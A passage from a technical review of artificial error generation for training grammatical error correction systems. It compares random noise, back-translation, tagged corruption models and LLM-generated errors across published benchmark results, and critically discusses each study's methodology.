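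Adding 0.6 million words of real data from W&I+LOCNESS raised scores on the test from the same corpus by more than ten points, about twice as much as adding 450 million words with artificial errors. The real data also helped more than the added artificial data on FCE, even though FCE has different topics and writers.

These figures don't show how much the artificial errors contributed in the end, because White and Rozovskaya didn't train a system on real data alone. They also report no significance tests, so the final difference on FCE could easily be due to chance.

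### Random noise against back-translation

Kiyono and colleagues compared back-translation with random noising, which fills sentences with placeholders and is much cruder than the spellchecker method. They also trained their correctors on 561,410 pairs of real learner sentences, tested them on a sample of 2,377 sentences from the W&I+LOCNESS development set, and averaged each result over five training runs.

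At first they trained on the real and artificial data together, using 1.4 million artificial pairs from the Simple English Wikipedia.

| Artificial errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 23.1 | 38.8 |
| Back-translation with sampling | 44.6 | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| Back-translation with random penalties | 42.5 | 31.3 | 39.7 |
| Random noise | 48.9 | 25.7 | 41.4 |

Random noise scored higher than back-translation, even though its sentences look nothing like learners' writing. Back-translation led to many more right corrections but also more wrong ones, so the result depends on the choice of score. Under the balanced F1, back-translation with random penalties would score higher, at 36.0 to 33.7.

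Kiyono and colleagues next pre-trained models on artificial data made from the full English Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on the real data. Their F0.5 scores are below; training on the real data alone gave 38.8.

| Artificial pairs | How the system used them | Random noise | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | together with real data | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| 14 million | together with real data | 40.1 | 40.3 |
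| 1.4 million | pre-training | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| 14 million | pre-training | 42.0 | 44.5 |

In pre-training, back-translation was 2.6 points better with 1.4 million pairs and 2.5 points better with 14 million. With 70 million pairs, it scored 45.9. Larger data sets did not help when the system trained on real and artificial pairs together. Kiyono and colleagues think that 14 million artificial pairs outweigh half a million real ones, and that fine-tuning avoids this because the last stage of training uses only real data.

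They don't explain why the order of the methods changed. Perhaps a network can easily tell a sentence full of placeholders from an essay, so random noise interferes little with what it learns from real errors. Back-translated sentences resemble real ones, even when they only reword the original, so a network that trains on both at once may learn to make needless changes. The drop in precision from 46.6 to 42.5 fits this explanation. When the network pre-trains on back-translated sentences instead, fine-tuning gives it a chance to unlearn the habit, and its precision was higher than with real data alone.

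More data could partly compensate for crude errors here. Training on 14 million pairs with random noise gave a slightly higher score than training on 1.4 million pairs from back-translation (42.0 against 41.1).

The finished system combined several networks and added typing errors to 70 million back-translated pairs. It scored 69.8 on the BEA-2019 test and 65.0 on CoNLL-2014. UEDIN-MS, which used 100 million sentences of spellchecker noise and much the same real data, had scored 69.5 and 64.2. The systems differ in other ways, but a generator trained on hundreds of thousands of learners' sentences gave at most a small advantage over one that used a spellchecker.

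### Neural generators against rules

*The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction* (Htut and Tetreault, 2019) seems to show a much larger advantage for trained generators. Htut and Tetreault used four neural designs both to make errors and to correct them: a convolutional network, a Transformer, and two networks called PRPN and ON-LSTM that are designed to learn the structure of sentences. The real data were 1.14 million faulty sentences from NUCLE and the Cambridge Learner Corpus. They compared the neural generators with a rule-based program that swapped prepositions, determiners and word forms, then used a language model to avoid choosing the most probable version of the sentence, which might well be correct.

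The table shows F0.5 on CoNLL-2014 for systems trained on the real data plus artificial errors from the rules or from the two more successful neural generators.

| Corrector | Real data alone | 10,000 sentences from rules | 1 million from rules | 1 million from convolutional network | 1 million from Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 35.2 | 6.0 | 13.9 | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| Transformer | 36.3 | 13.5 | 21.6 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
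| PRPN | 43.6 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 38.6 | 29.4 |
| ON-LSTM | 36.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

The neural errors helped two of the correctors and harmed the other two, while all four scored far worse with the rule-based errors. That drop is so large that a fault in preparing the data or training the networks is a more likely cause than unrealistic errors. Ten thousand sentences with rule-based errors made up less than 1% of the training data, yet they cut the convolutional network's score by more than four fifths. White and Rozovskaya's system had a similar convolutional design and worked reasonably well when almost 99% of its training text was spellchecker noise. Other results are also erratic. With errors from the Transformer generator, the Transformer corrector's score fell from 36.3 to 20.1 with 10,000 sentences and rose to 43.9 with 50,000.

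The results for neural generators are more plausible, though still noisy. Every corrector scored lower with two million artificial sentences than it did at its best with fewer. Htut and Tetreault think the artificial errors then outweigh the real ones, much as Kiyono and colleagues found when they trained on everything together. Some of the artificial errors were strange, such as "not much downward" in place of "not much better". The convolutional and Transformer correctors still improved, so they could evidently tolerate some unrealistic errors.

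Artificial errors helped more when real data was scarce. When NUCLE was the correctors' only real training data, adding a million artificial sentences raised the Transformer's score from 11.2 to 22.8 and PRPN's from 8.3 to 26.2. However, the generators had also learned from the Cambridge corpus, so the correctors indirectly received information about a million other learner sentences. A developer with only NUCLE couldn't have made these errors. Correctors trained only on artificial data scored 12.8 at best.

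### What real data repairs

Choe and colleagues measured how much later training on real data can make up for crude artificial errors. They pre-trained their system on either reversed learner corrections or random noise, which inserted, deleted and replaced words with a probability of 0.1 each and shuffled some words. They then trained both versions on roughly 700,000 pairs of learner sentences and fine-tuned them on the W&I part of that data. In a second experiment, they used only 3,000 real sentences, both to make errors and to train the system. The table gives F0.5 on the BEA-2019 test.

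| Real data available | After | Random noise | Reversed corrections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 700,000 pairs | pre-training | 32.25 | 54.82 | 22.57 |
| | training on real data | 57.00 | 62.28 | 5.28 |
| | fine-tuning on W&I | 60.22 | 63.05 | 2.83 |
| 3,000 pairs | pre-training | 32.01 | 51.71 | 19.70 |
| | training on real data | 35.44 | 55.98 | 20.54 |

Training on real sentence pairs closed most of the gap between random noise and learner-like errors when there were many pairs, but none of it when there were only 3,000. Those 3,000 pairs were far more useful as a source of artificial errors. A system pre-trained on errors made by reversing their corrections scored 51.71 before any training on real sentences, only three points less than when the error-generating program had eleven times as many pairs to work from. Pre-training on random noise alone seems to have added nothing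 to the spellchecker that the system runs first, which scores 32.69 by itself.

A poor score after pre-training doesn't mean that the pre-training was useless, though. UEDIN-MS is the clearest example. Grundkiewicz and colleagues report these scores for a single model on the W&I+LOCNESS development set:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 47.1 | 30.2 | 42.37 |
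| Spellchecker noise only | 43.2 | 10.6 | 26.76 |
| Spellchecker noise, then real data | 54.8 | 34.2 | 48.92 |

The model trained on noise alone found about a tenth of the errors. After fine-tuning, it found more than a third and had higher precision and recall than a model trained only on real data. Pre-training presumably taught it a good deal about correct English, and the real data then taught it which changes learners need and how often to make them.

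With plenty of real data, learner-based errors still have a fairly consistent advantage: 2.8 points for Choe and colleagues, 2.5 for Kiyono and colleagues with 14 million pairs, and 1.7 for White and Rozovskaya. But all three figures come from tests on W&I+LOCNESS, and in each case the learner data behind the artificial errors included, or probably included, writing from the same source. On FCE, where the learner-based errors lacked this advantage, White and Rozovskaya found practically no difference. Choe and colleagues also list a rival system that pre-trained on random errors and scored 61.15 on CoNLL-2014, compared with 57.50 for their own, when neither used W&I+LOCNESS. The two systems also differed in design, so the gap can't be attributed to the type of error alone.

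The BEA-2019 competition shows how teams performed without most of their real data. The table lists the five best teams in the track that allowed little learner data, along with their scores in the main track.

| Team | Main track | Little learner data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEDIN-MS | 69.47 | 64.24 | 5.23 |
| Kakao&Brain | 69.00 | 58.80 | 10.20 |
| LAIX | 66.78 | 51.81 | 14.97 |
| CAMB-CUED | 63.72 | 50.88 | 12.84 |
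| UFAL | 59.39 | 44.13 | 15.26 |

Bryant and colleagues concluded from the results that the quality of artificial data is key in this track. If quality means resemblance to learners' errors, the two leading teams' results are poor evidence for this conclusion. Kakao&Brain had more lifelike errors than UEDIN-MS but lost twice as much. UEDIN-MS had more artificial data, as well as two million edits from Wikipedia's revision history, filtered to resemble the development set. In the team's own tests, fine-tuning on these edits raised F0.5 from 26.76 to 38.97. Genuine corrections seem to help even when most of the writers weren't learners.

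Comparing the two UEDIN-MS systems also shows what learner data adds to such edits. On the development set, the version with learner corpora scored about nine points higher on beginners' and intermediate learners' texts and six points higher on advanced learners' texts. The scores on native speakers' texts were practically equal, at 50.11 and 50.01. Learner data made little difference for spelling (75 with it, 73 without), noun number (60 against 57) or subject-verb agreement (69 against 66). It made a large difference for punctuation (53 against 38), wrong verbs (34 against 21) and word order (40 against 15). Spellchecker noise swaps neighbouring words at random, which evidently prepares a system poorly for the word-order mistakes that learners make.

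Some errors remained difficult even with all the learner data. Bryant and colleagues found that the top systems in the main track scored below 50 on adjectives, adverbs, conjunctions, nouns and verbs, where the writer has usually chosen the wrong word rather than the wrong form. There are thousands of such words, each with its own likely substitutes, so most confusions are rare even in a large corpus. The right correction also often depends on what the writer meant. Spellchecker noise replaces words without regard to meaning, and reversed corrections mostly leave content words alone or change only their endings. Neither gives a system much practice with these mistakes before it trains on the real data.

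## Does the mix of error types have to match?

White and Rozovskaya's two systems were each best at correcting the types of error they had practised on, which suggests that artificial errors should come in the same proportions as real ones. But their two error generators also produced different errors within each type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of proportions. A proper test needs one generator that can produce any mix of types. Stahlberg and Kumar built one at Google and described it in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models* (2021).

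### A generator with a label for each type

Their tagged corruption model is a form of back-translation with one extra input, a label for the type of error. The labels are the 25 types that ERRANT distinguishes. To train the model, Stahlberg and Kumar ran ERRANT on learner sentences and their corrections, then put the label in front of the corrected sentence. A sentence with errors of three types appears three times in the training data, once with each label. The trained model reads a label and a clean sentence and writes a version with that kind of error. Here are three of its outputs for "There were a lot of sheep":

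| Label | Output |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | There was a lot of sheep. |
| Determiner | There were lot of sheep. |
| Noun inflection | There were a lot of sheeps. |

Some of the other outputs are less useful because they don't contain the type of error their label names. The conjunction label produced "And there were a lot of sheep", the adverb label "There were a lot of sheep there", and the label for miscellaneous errors "There were many sheep". All of these are correct English. The label for wrongly inflected verbs produced "sheeps", a wrongly inflected noun. The mix of errors in the finished text can therefore differ somewhat from the mix of labels.

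Labels also help with the one-to-many problem, which makes plain back-translation leave too many sentences unchanged. A label pushes the model towards errors it would otherwise rarely produce. Stahlberg and Kumar show two sentences for which their unlabelled model's top output was the original and its second only left out "the". Overall, most of the errors this model made were in punctuation.

They tried a standard translation network and Seq2Edits, a network that writes a list of edits instead of a whole sentence. Each edit consists of an error type, the position where the edit ends and the replacement. Because the type is part of the output, they could rule out any output that lacked the requested type.

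### Deciding which sentence gets which error

Stahlberg and Kumar controlled the mix of error types by labeling each clean sentence with one type. The simplest way to choose the label is to draw it at random. If determiner errors make up 10% of the errors in the target text, every sentence has a 10% chance of getting the determiner label, regardless of its wording.

They also tried drawing the label first and then picking a suitable sentence for it. The chance of picking sentence n for label t is

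P(yₙ | t, xₙ) / Σₘ P(yₘ | t, xₘ)

where xₙ is the clean sentence, yₙ is its faulty version, and P is the probability that the model assigns to that version. Finally, they searched for the best overall assignment, the one that makes the sum of log P(yₙ | tₙ, xₙ) as high as possible while the number of sentences with each label still matches the chosen mix.

The best overall assignment tends to put each error where the model gives it a high probability, so one might expect it to produce the best data. For the sheep sentence, the model's output has a probability of about 64% when the requested error is an agreement error, but only about 4% when it is a wrong noun ("There were a lot of seep"). The search would therefore tend to use this sentence for an agreement error.

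The best overall assignment of labels to sentences made worse training data than drawing labels at random. With the three versions of Seq2Edits that forced the requested type to appear, correctors trained on that assignment had an F0.5 between 42.7 and 43.3, compared with 46.2 to 48.0 for random labels. When Stahlberg and Kumar only put the label in front of the sentence, without forcing the type, the difference was under one point. They suspect that the assignment makes the errors duller and more systematic. If agreement errors mostly end up in sentences that begin with "There were", a corrector has few examples of them elsewhere to learn from. Drawing labels at random also takes far less computation, because the model processes each sentence once instead of 25 times.

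### Fine-tuning on the same correct sentences

The main experiment began with a corrector already trained on Wikipedia revisions, round-trip translations and Lang-8. Stahlberg and Kumar took about 60,000 corrected sentences from the W&I and FCE training sets and discarded the learners' original versions. Each generator then made new faulty versions of these sentences, and the researchers fine-tuned the same corrector on each set. The error-type labels followed the mix of error types in the W&I+LOCNESS development set, which was also the test set. The table shows results for labels drawn at random.

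| Errors in the fine-tuning data | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning on these sentences | 57.0 | 12.8 | 33.7 |
| Standard network, no labels | 57.6 | 20.6 | 42.4 |
| Standard network, labels | 53.5 | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Seq2Edits, no labels | 53.4 | 20.6 | 40.5 |
| Seq2Edits, labels | 54.4 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| Seq2Edits, labels, best version | 59.4 | 27.2 | 48.0 |
| Learners' real errors | 56.5 | 35.2 | 50.4 |

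The best artificial errors without labels produced about half of the improvement that real errors did, and the best ones with labels produced 86%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of labels. The score of 48.0 with labels is the highest of 15 combinations of network and assignment method, all compared on the test data, and the version that Stahlberg and Kumar used in their later experiments scored 46.3. The score of 42.4 without labels also comes from a different kind of network. Adding labels raised F0.5 by 5.8 points with Seq2Edits but lowered it by 3.6 with the standard network, although the labels followed the same mix. So matching the mix of labels is not enough to make good training data.

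Training on real errors still gave better results because it led to higher recall. The W&I training set averages nearly two marked errors per sentence, but the generator received only one label per sentence, so the corrector trained on its output probably learned to make too few corrections.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from matching the test's proportions of error types, because adding labels also spread the errors over more types and probably increased their number. Stahlberg and Kumar didn't try fine-tuning on a uniform mix, with each label on 4% of the sentences, which would have shown whether the proportions mattered.

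### Native writers and learners

In another experiment, they did compare different type mixes during fine-tuning, using the same generator and the same correct sentences throughout. They divided the development set into texts by beginners, intermediate learners, advanced learners and native speakers, then split each group into two parts of about 500 sentences. They took a type mix from one part and tested on the other. Native speakers make relatively more punctuation and spelling errors, and learners make more errors with determiners. The table gives F0.5 scores.

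| Errors in the fine-tuning data | Test: beginners | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, beginners' mix | 47.4 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Artificial, intermediate mix | 47.1 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Artificial, advanced mix | 47.1 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Artificial, native mix | 47.8 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Learners' real errors | 50.3 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 42.1 |

On native text, a corrector trained on artificial errors in native proportions scored slightly higher than one trained on real errors by learners of various levels, 42.9 to 42.1. The three learner mixes were more or less interchangeable. Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that the method can't distinguish between learners of different levels, but that the right mix of error types is crucial for adapting a corrector to native English.

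The rest of the table makes this explanation hard to accept, because matching should have given the native mix a clear advantage only on native text. Instead, the native mix was the best artificial mix for every group, including beginners. It beat the average of the three learner mixes by 4.2 points on native text, 3.8 points on advanced learners' text and 3.1 points on intermediate learners' text. On advanced learners' text, their own mix did worst of all.

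The native mix seems to have made better training data, perhaps because the punctuation and spelling labels produce errors more reliably than the adverb or conjunction labels, which often leave the sentence correct. The 0.8-point lead over real errors is also small for a test of about 500 sentences.

### Pre-training on 200 million sentences

The pre-training experiments did include a uniform mix. Stahlberg and Kumar ran their generator on 200 million random sentences from C4, a large collection of web text, and published the result as C4_200M. They added it to 346 million pairs from Wikipedia revisions and round-trip translation, pre-trained a corrector on all of this data, and fine-tuned it first on Lang-8 and then on the W&I and FCE data.

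They repeated this with several type mixes. Three came from the development sets W&I+LOCNESS, CoNLL-2013 and JFLEG, a collection of sentences that editors corrected for fluency. For each mix, the generator produced words by either beam search or sampling. The table shows F0.5 after fine-tuning for the best of five training runs.

| Type mix in C4_200M | W&I+LOCNESS, beam search | W&I+LOCNESS, sampling | CoNLL-2013, beam search | CoNLL-2013, sampling |
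|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 51.9 | 51.4 | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| W&I+LOCNESS | 52.9 | 54.7 | 50.7 | 51.9 |
| CoNLL-2013 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| JFLEG | 53.1 | 53.8 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| Uniform | 53.8 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 51.1 |

All the labelled versions beat the unlabelled ones. With sampling, which mostly worked better, the matched mix scored 54.7 on W&I+LOCNESS and the uniform mix 54.5. With beam search, the uniform mix scored 0.9 higher. Counting JFLEG as well, there are six cases in which one of the four labelled mixes came from the test itself. That mix scored highest in two of them and lowest in three, so matching doesn't seem to have helped.

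Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that in pre-training, having diverse errors matters more than following a particular mix. This may be partly because the data set is large enough to include many examples of even rare errors, whichever mix is used. Wrongly inflected verbs such as "eated" make up about 0.04% of the errors in the W&I+LOCNESS training data. With that mix, 200 million sentences would still include about 80,000 labels for such errors, compared with 8 million in a uniform mix.

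The corrector can also learn how common each error type is from fine-tuning on real data. Felice gave this as the reason real frequencies helped an older kind of system only when it had no real data. However, C4_200M made up only a little over a third of the pre-training pairs here, which would weaken the effect of any mix of error types in it.

A smaller experiment shows how much labels help before any fine-tuning on learner data. Stahlberg and Kumar corrupted the corrected sentences from Wikipedia's revision history in three ways and pre-trained a corrector on each version together with the original revisions. F0.5 was 14.3 with unlabelled errors, 24.3 with round-trip translation through German and 33.3 with labelled errors. The corrector trained on unlabelled errors fixed only 4% of the test errors, compared with 20% for the one trained on labelled errors. This low recall suggests that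 the unlabelled corruption model added too few errors, as well as the wrong types.

### Variety of what?

Wang and colleagues found in 2019 that copying the real mix of error types isn't always best. In pre-training experiments with random errors, they held the error rate fixed and varied the shares of missing words, unnecessary words and replacements. These shares were 29%, 12% and 59% in the real data they used for fine-tuning.

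The mix most similar to the real data, with 60% replacements, did worst of those tested. It didn't even improve the correction of replacements. The best mix had 36% missing words, 55% unnecessary words and 9% replacements. It was chosen to compensate for the real data, so that each type made up about a third of all the errors in the corrector's training data. Balancing the types in back-translated text also helped. But the program that made these mixes inserted random words, so its replacement errors looked nothing like a learner's confusion of two prepositions. The real data may therefore have provided the only useful training on replacements.

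Koyama and colleagues tested variety more directly by switching groups of their 188 error modules on and off. They pre-trained each corrector on 16 million sentences, fine-tuned it on real data and averaged the F0.5 scores of five runs on the BEA-2019 test. A corrector trained only on real data scored 59.09. Pre-training with two general operations, which delete common words and fill gaps with predicted words, raised the score to 64.30, and using all the modules raised it to 67.32.

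Most of that last gain came from two groups of errors. Adding only spelling, punctuation and similar errors to the general operations gave a score of 66.11, and adding only function-word errors gave 65.79. Leaving the word-order modules out of the full set raised the score slightly, to 67.60. Each additional group also put more errors into the text, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of variety from that of the error rate.

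The most detailed comparison of variety and closeness to real errors is by Ye, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MixEdit*. They looked at specific edits, such as writing "in" for "on", and compared how often each one occurs in the artificial and the real data. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(e) × log(P(e) / Q(e))

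Here P(e) and Q(e) are the shares of edit e in the two data sets. Closeness is the inverse of the average divergence in both directions:

closeness = 1 / (½ KL(artificial, real) + ½ KL(real, artificial))

Variety is the entropy of the edits, −Σ P(e) × log P(e), which is high when a data set contains many different edits and none of them dominates.

Ye and colleagues also kept the correct sentences fixed and changed only the errors, as Stahlberg and Kumar had. They took the correct sentences from FCE, NUCLE and W&I+LOCNESS and trained a corrector on each version. The table includes their own method, MixEdit, which replaces each error in a learner's sentence with another that learners have made in place of the same correct words. For reversed corrections and back-translation, the table shows the setting with the highest F0.5.

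| Errors | Closeness | Variety | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | | 8.78 | 56.03 | 37.60 | 51.03 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 10.70 | 20.49 | 12.94 | 18.35 |
| Round-trip translation | 0.75 | 10.54 | 20.59 | 38.41 | 22.70 |
| Reversed corrections | 1.77 | 7.92 | 42.14 | 37.51 | 41.13 |
| Back-translation | 1.57 | 8.22 | 49.29 | 42.99 | 47.89 |
| MixEdit | 2.33 | 8.52 | 57.72 | 33.24 | 50.31 |

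Random noise had the greatest variety of errors and the lowest score, so variety evidently helps only if the errors are ones people might make. This doesn't contradict Stahlberg and Kumar, because their uniform mix changes only how common each error type is, and the model still imitates learners' errors within each type.

Across the five artificial methods, the correlation between closeness and F0.5 is 0.95 if we use only the best setting of each method, but 0.76 if we include all 13 settings that Ye and colleagues report. Reversed corrections were closest to the real data (1.93) at a setting with an F0.5 of only 34.82. A setting that inserted more errors was less close but scored 41.13.

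In back-translation, stronger random penalties increased variety from 6.96 to 8.84 and recall from 7.36 to 50.64, while precision peaked at intermediate penalties. Ye and colleagues see variety as a trade-off between precision and recall, but stronger penalties also produce more errors, which would have much the same effect. MixEdit's near tie with real data also isn't entirely due to its choice of errors, since it keeps the number and positions of the learners' original errors.

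Closeness to real errors mattered much less when the correctors were then trained on real data. Ye and colleagues also pre-trained correctors on eight million artificial pairs and then fine-tuned them on about 2.4 million real ones. Back-translation had been 25 points ahead of round-trip translation when each was the only source of errors. After fine-tuning on real pairs, it was ahead by half a point on the BEA-2019 test, 73.0 to 72.5.

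Large language models can easily be asked for a specific type of error, but the errors they produce may vary little within that type. Park, Park and Lim (2024), in *ChatLang-8*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for conjunction errors and found that the conjunction was "and" or "but" in 97 of the 100 sentences they examined. When they had the model list candidate words first and then picked one at random, the sample contained more than 50 different expressions.

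Their finished data set has about a million sentence pairs spread almost evenly over 23 error types. A standard network trained on it scored an F0.5 of 41.12 on CoNLL-2014, compared with 33.58 for the same network trained on Lang-8, which is about the same size. This comparison doesn't show that the even mix helped, because the language model wrote the correct sentences as well as the faulty ones, and Lang-8 is unreliable. In the same study, a larger pre-trained network scored 24.29 after training on Lang-8, nine points below the smaller one, so something may have gone wrong in training.

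### Several errors in one sentence

Stahlberg and Kumar (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Low-resource Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, list several drawbacks of drawing one label at random for each sentence. A sentence without a conjunction can get the conjunction label, the model doesn't always make the requested error, and single labels can't represent how errors of different types depend on one another. They used the method again anyway, for German, Spanish, Romanian and Russian, and pre-training on the resulting data improved fine-tuned correctors of every size they tried. They matched the mix of labels to each language's development set and didn't test any other mix.

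*Judge a Sentence by Its Content to Generate Grammatical Errors* (Rahman, 2022) uses two models. The first predicts which types of error a learner would make in a given correct sentence, and the second inserts all of them together. One training example, labelled with possessive, pronoun and miscellaneous errors, changes "His Kanji ability is much better than mine" to "His Kanji 's ability is much better than me".

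Rahman trained the first model on Lang-8, where a few error types are very common and others almost never occur. So that the model would also predict the rare types, Rahman repeated examples of them in the training data and accepted any label with a predicted probability above 0.3 instead of the usual 0.5. Only about 40% of the predicted labels matched errors that the learner had made. This may not be a problem, since another learner might well have made the other errors.

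Rahman generated 700,000 sentence pairs this way and compared them with a random sample of the same size from C4_200M, training the same small corrector on each.

| Training data | W&I+LOCNESS precision | Recall | F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4_200M sample | 33.47 | 14.18 | 26.31 | 50.25 | 14.72 | 33.89 |
| Several predicted labels | 40.72 | 14.93 | 30.29 | 45.73 | 16.96 | 34.15 |

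The new data did four points better on W&I+LOCNESS, about equally well on CoNLL-2014 and slightly worse on JFLEG. It isn't clear what caused the gain on W&I+LOCNESS, because Rahman simultaneously changed the number of errors per sentence, the way of choosing their types and the model that inserted them. If the additional errors were responsible, we would expect mainly higher recall, but the improvement was almost entirely in precision. Choosing types that suit the sentence might raise precision because it should produce fewer invalid errors. When Rahman added the new data to real data from Lang-8 and FCE, F0.5 on W&I+LOCNESS rose only from 44.02 to 44.65.

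More recent generators often let a large language model choose the error types. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google uses for text typed on phones. The researchers prompt Gemini Ultra to act as an English teacher, work out which mistakes students are likely to make in a given sentence, and insert them. More than 80% of the results have two or three grammatical errors. The model then tries to correct its own faulty sentence, and the researchers keep the pair only if this restores the original exactly. About 40% of the pairs fail this check, which should remove many changes that aren't errors.

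Verbs account for 52% of the grammatical errors in this data, a far larger share than in learner corpora. Zhang and colleagues checked that every error type was present but didn't adjust the proportions. They focused on matching the text, giving more weight to sentences that resemble what people type on their phones. The weights depend only on the correct version of each sentence, so the errors don't directly affect them.

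## Do more human-like errors train better systems?

Most researchers have judged artificial errors only by how well the system trained on them performs. A few have also checked how human the errors look, either by showing sentences to a reader or by comparing the data set with a learner corpus. Errors that do well on these checks often train better systems, but in several cases less convincing errors worked as well or better.

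### Patterns and translation in error detection

Rei, Felice and colleagues (2017) compared two ways of learning to generate errors in *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns*. Both methods learned from the FCE exam essays, then put errors into the corrected versions of those essays and into example sentences from a vocabulary list for learners. The researchers trained systems that mark each word as right or wrong but don't correct it.

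One generator reverses corrections. If an annotator changed "We went shop on Saturday" to "We went shopping on Saturday", the program stores both forms of the verb with the parts of speech on either side. It can then replace "shopping" with "shop" wherever the word stands between a past-tense verb and a preposition. It kept 35,625 patterns, each occurring at least five times. The other generator uses statistical translation, an older technique than neural back-translation. It learned to turn corrected sentences into the learners' originals.

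Rei and colleagues show the errors that the pattern program and the translation system added to a sentence describing "a well-mixed class with equal numbers of boys and girls" who are about 20 years old. The pattern program wrote "boys an girls" and "20 year old", and the translation system wrote "equals numbers". These are all believable mistakes. An earlier program by Felice and Yuan, included for comparison, changed the opening "We are" to "We am", which a learner who can use "well-mixed" is unlikely to write.

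| Training data | FCE precision | FCE recall | FCE F0.5 | CoNLL-2014 F0.5, annotator 1 | CoNLL-2014 F0.5, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors only | 53.91 | 26.88 | 44.84 | 16.52 | 24.57 |
| plus Felice and Yuan's errors | 58.77 | 25.55 | 46.54 | 18.88 | 27.72 |
| plus patterns | 62.47 | 24.70 | 47.81 | 19.47 | 28.49 |
| plus translation | 58.38 | 28.84 | 48.37 | 19.73 | 28.39 |
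| plus patterns and translation | 60.67 | 28.08 | 49.11 | 21.87 | 30.13 |

The program with the least believable example helped least, but it was also limited to five types of error, which make up only 36% of the errors in the CoNLL-2014 training data. The two newer generators were about equally useful, though patterns gave higher precision and translation gave higher recall.

Combining the artificial errors from both generators worked best on every test. Rei and colleagues attribute this to the generators making different errors. But the combination presumably also contained twice as much artificial text, and they found separately that a detector improves when it is trained on several faulty versions of the same sentence.

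### Can a reader tell artificial errors from real ones?

*Wronging a Right* (Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2018) replaced the statistical translation system with a small neural network trained on the same FCE essays. The table shows F0.5 for the detector that Rei and colleagues used.

| Artificial errors | FCE | CoNLL-2014, annotator 1 | CoNLL-2014, annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result of Rei and colleagues | 49.1 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
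| None | 48.2 | 17.4 | 25.5 |
| In the vocabulary list's sentences | 54.6 | 23.3 | 31.4 |
| In Simple English Wikipedia | 52.7 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| In both of these and in FCE | 55.6 | 28.3 | 35.5 |

The best version beat the earlier record by more than five points on every test. On FCE, about half of that lead did not come from the artificial errors, because the detector trained only on real errors already scored 48.2, compared with 44.84 in the earlier study. On CoNLL-2014, the two studies' detectors trained only on real errors scored within a point of each other, so the comparison is fairer.

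Kasewa and colleagues also tested whether the errors looked human. They mixed 50 artificial sentences with 50 real faulty sentences from FCE and asked one person to mark only the sentences they felt sure were artificial. They repeated this for three ways of choosing the network's output: taking the most probable word each time, sampling, and beam search. The numbers of marked sentences below follow from the published precision and recall.

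| Choice of words | Marked as artificial | Marked correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word | 16 | 13 | 81.25 | 26.00 | 39.39 |
| Sampling | 22 | 14 | 63.63 | 28.00 | 38.89 |
| Beam search | 14 | 7 | 50.00 | 14.00 | 22.22 |

Kasewa and colleagues conclude from the low F1 scores that most of their sentences pass for human. F1 is a poor measure of this. Someone who tossed a coin for each sentence would score about 50, and someone who marked every sentence would score 67, so a score of 39.39 mostly reflects how few sentences the reader marked.

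Precision is more informative. When the network always took the most probable word, 13 of the 16 sentences the reader marked were artificial. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, so the reader could recognise some of the artificial sentences. With beam search, the reader did no better than chance. But the test used only one reader and 100 sentences per method, and a cautious reader may have correctly suspected sentences that they left unmarked.

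The test also can't reveal a wrong mix of errors, because the reader sees one sentence at a time. Kasewa and colleagues classified a sample of their artificial errors by hand and found that the mix differed greatly from that in FCE. With beam search, nouns accounted for 43% of the errors that they could assign to a part of speech, compared with 13% in FCE, and verbs for 16%, compared with 34%. Misspellings made up only 4% of all the errors, compared with 11%. The test also doesn't check whether each artificial error is really an error. A harmless rewording may well pass for human writing, but training on it teaches a detector to mark correct words as wrong.

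The beam-search errors were the hardest to spot and also trained the best detectors, which somewhat supports the idea that convincing errors are useful. Their mix of parts of speech can't explain why they trained better detectors, since the other two methods overproduced noun errors slightly less, but their variety might. Xie and colleagues found that ordinary beam search makes too few errors, but Kasewa and colleagues used ten versions of each sentence, apparently from a beam of 11 candidates, and at most one of the ten can be the unchanged original.

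The sampling method could add little variety. It raised each word's probability to the 20th power (1/τ, with τ = 0.05) before drawing, so a word half as probable as the most probable one would come up about once in a million draws.

### Mistakes made by translation systems

Round-trip translation uses errors made by translation systems. If systems translating from a language make the same kinds of errors as its native speakers, translating through French should produce French speakers' errors. Hashemi and Hwa (2014) tested this in *A Comparison of MT Errors and ESL Errors*. They compared essays by learners who spoke German, Czech, Spanish or French with news translated into English from those languages, using one good and one poor system for each.

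| | Learners | Translation systems |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 5–13 | 55–89 |
| Share of errors in word choice | 14–44% | 67–70% |
| Punctuation | 12–55% | 6–10% |
| Articles | 4–18% | 7–9% |
| Noun number | 2.1–5.3% | 0.3–0.5% |

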